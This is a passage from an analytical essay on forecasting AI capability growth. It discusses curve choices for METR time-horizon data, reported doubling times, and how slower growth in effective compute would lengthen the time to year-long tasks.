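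A forecast depends as much on the choice of curve as on the data. METR rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off, because the horizon data don't yet show any slowing. Until they do, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit such a curve, but it isn't evidence that growth will never level off. A hyperbola instead assumes that growth accelerates, and its forecast depends heavily on how much the doubling time has already shrunk. Zvi remarks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away, but that extrapolation depends on this kind of acceleration continuing.

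*METR Time Horizons* also included a more cautious projection than its others, in which growth slows and the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no sign of this slowdown, although a recent change has little immediate effect on a trend fitted to several years of data.

Slower growth in compute could still slow progress. In Fogelson and colleagues' formulas, the index rises steadily only if effective compute grows by the same factor each year. If that factor fell from ten to about three, its logarithm would halve, and the index would gain seven or eight points a year instead of 15. Task length would then double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, and the step from one-week to one-year tasks would take about 41 months instead of 20. Better algorithms and extra chips both increase effective compute, so if METR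 is right that AI research assistants caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, those assistants could offset some of the lost growth in hardware.
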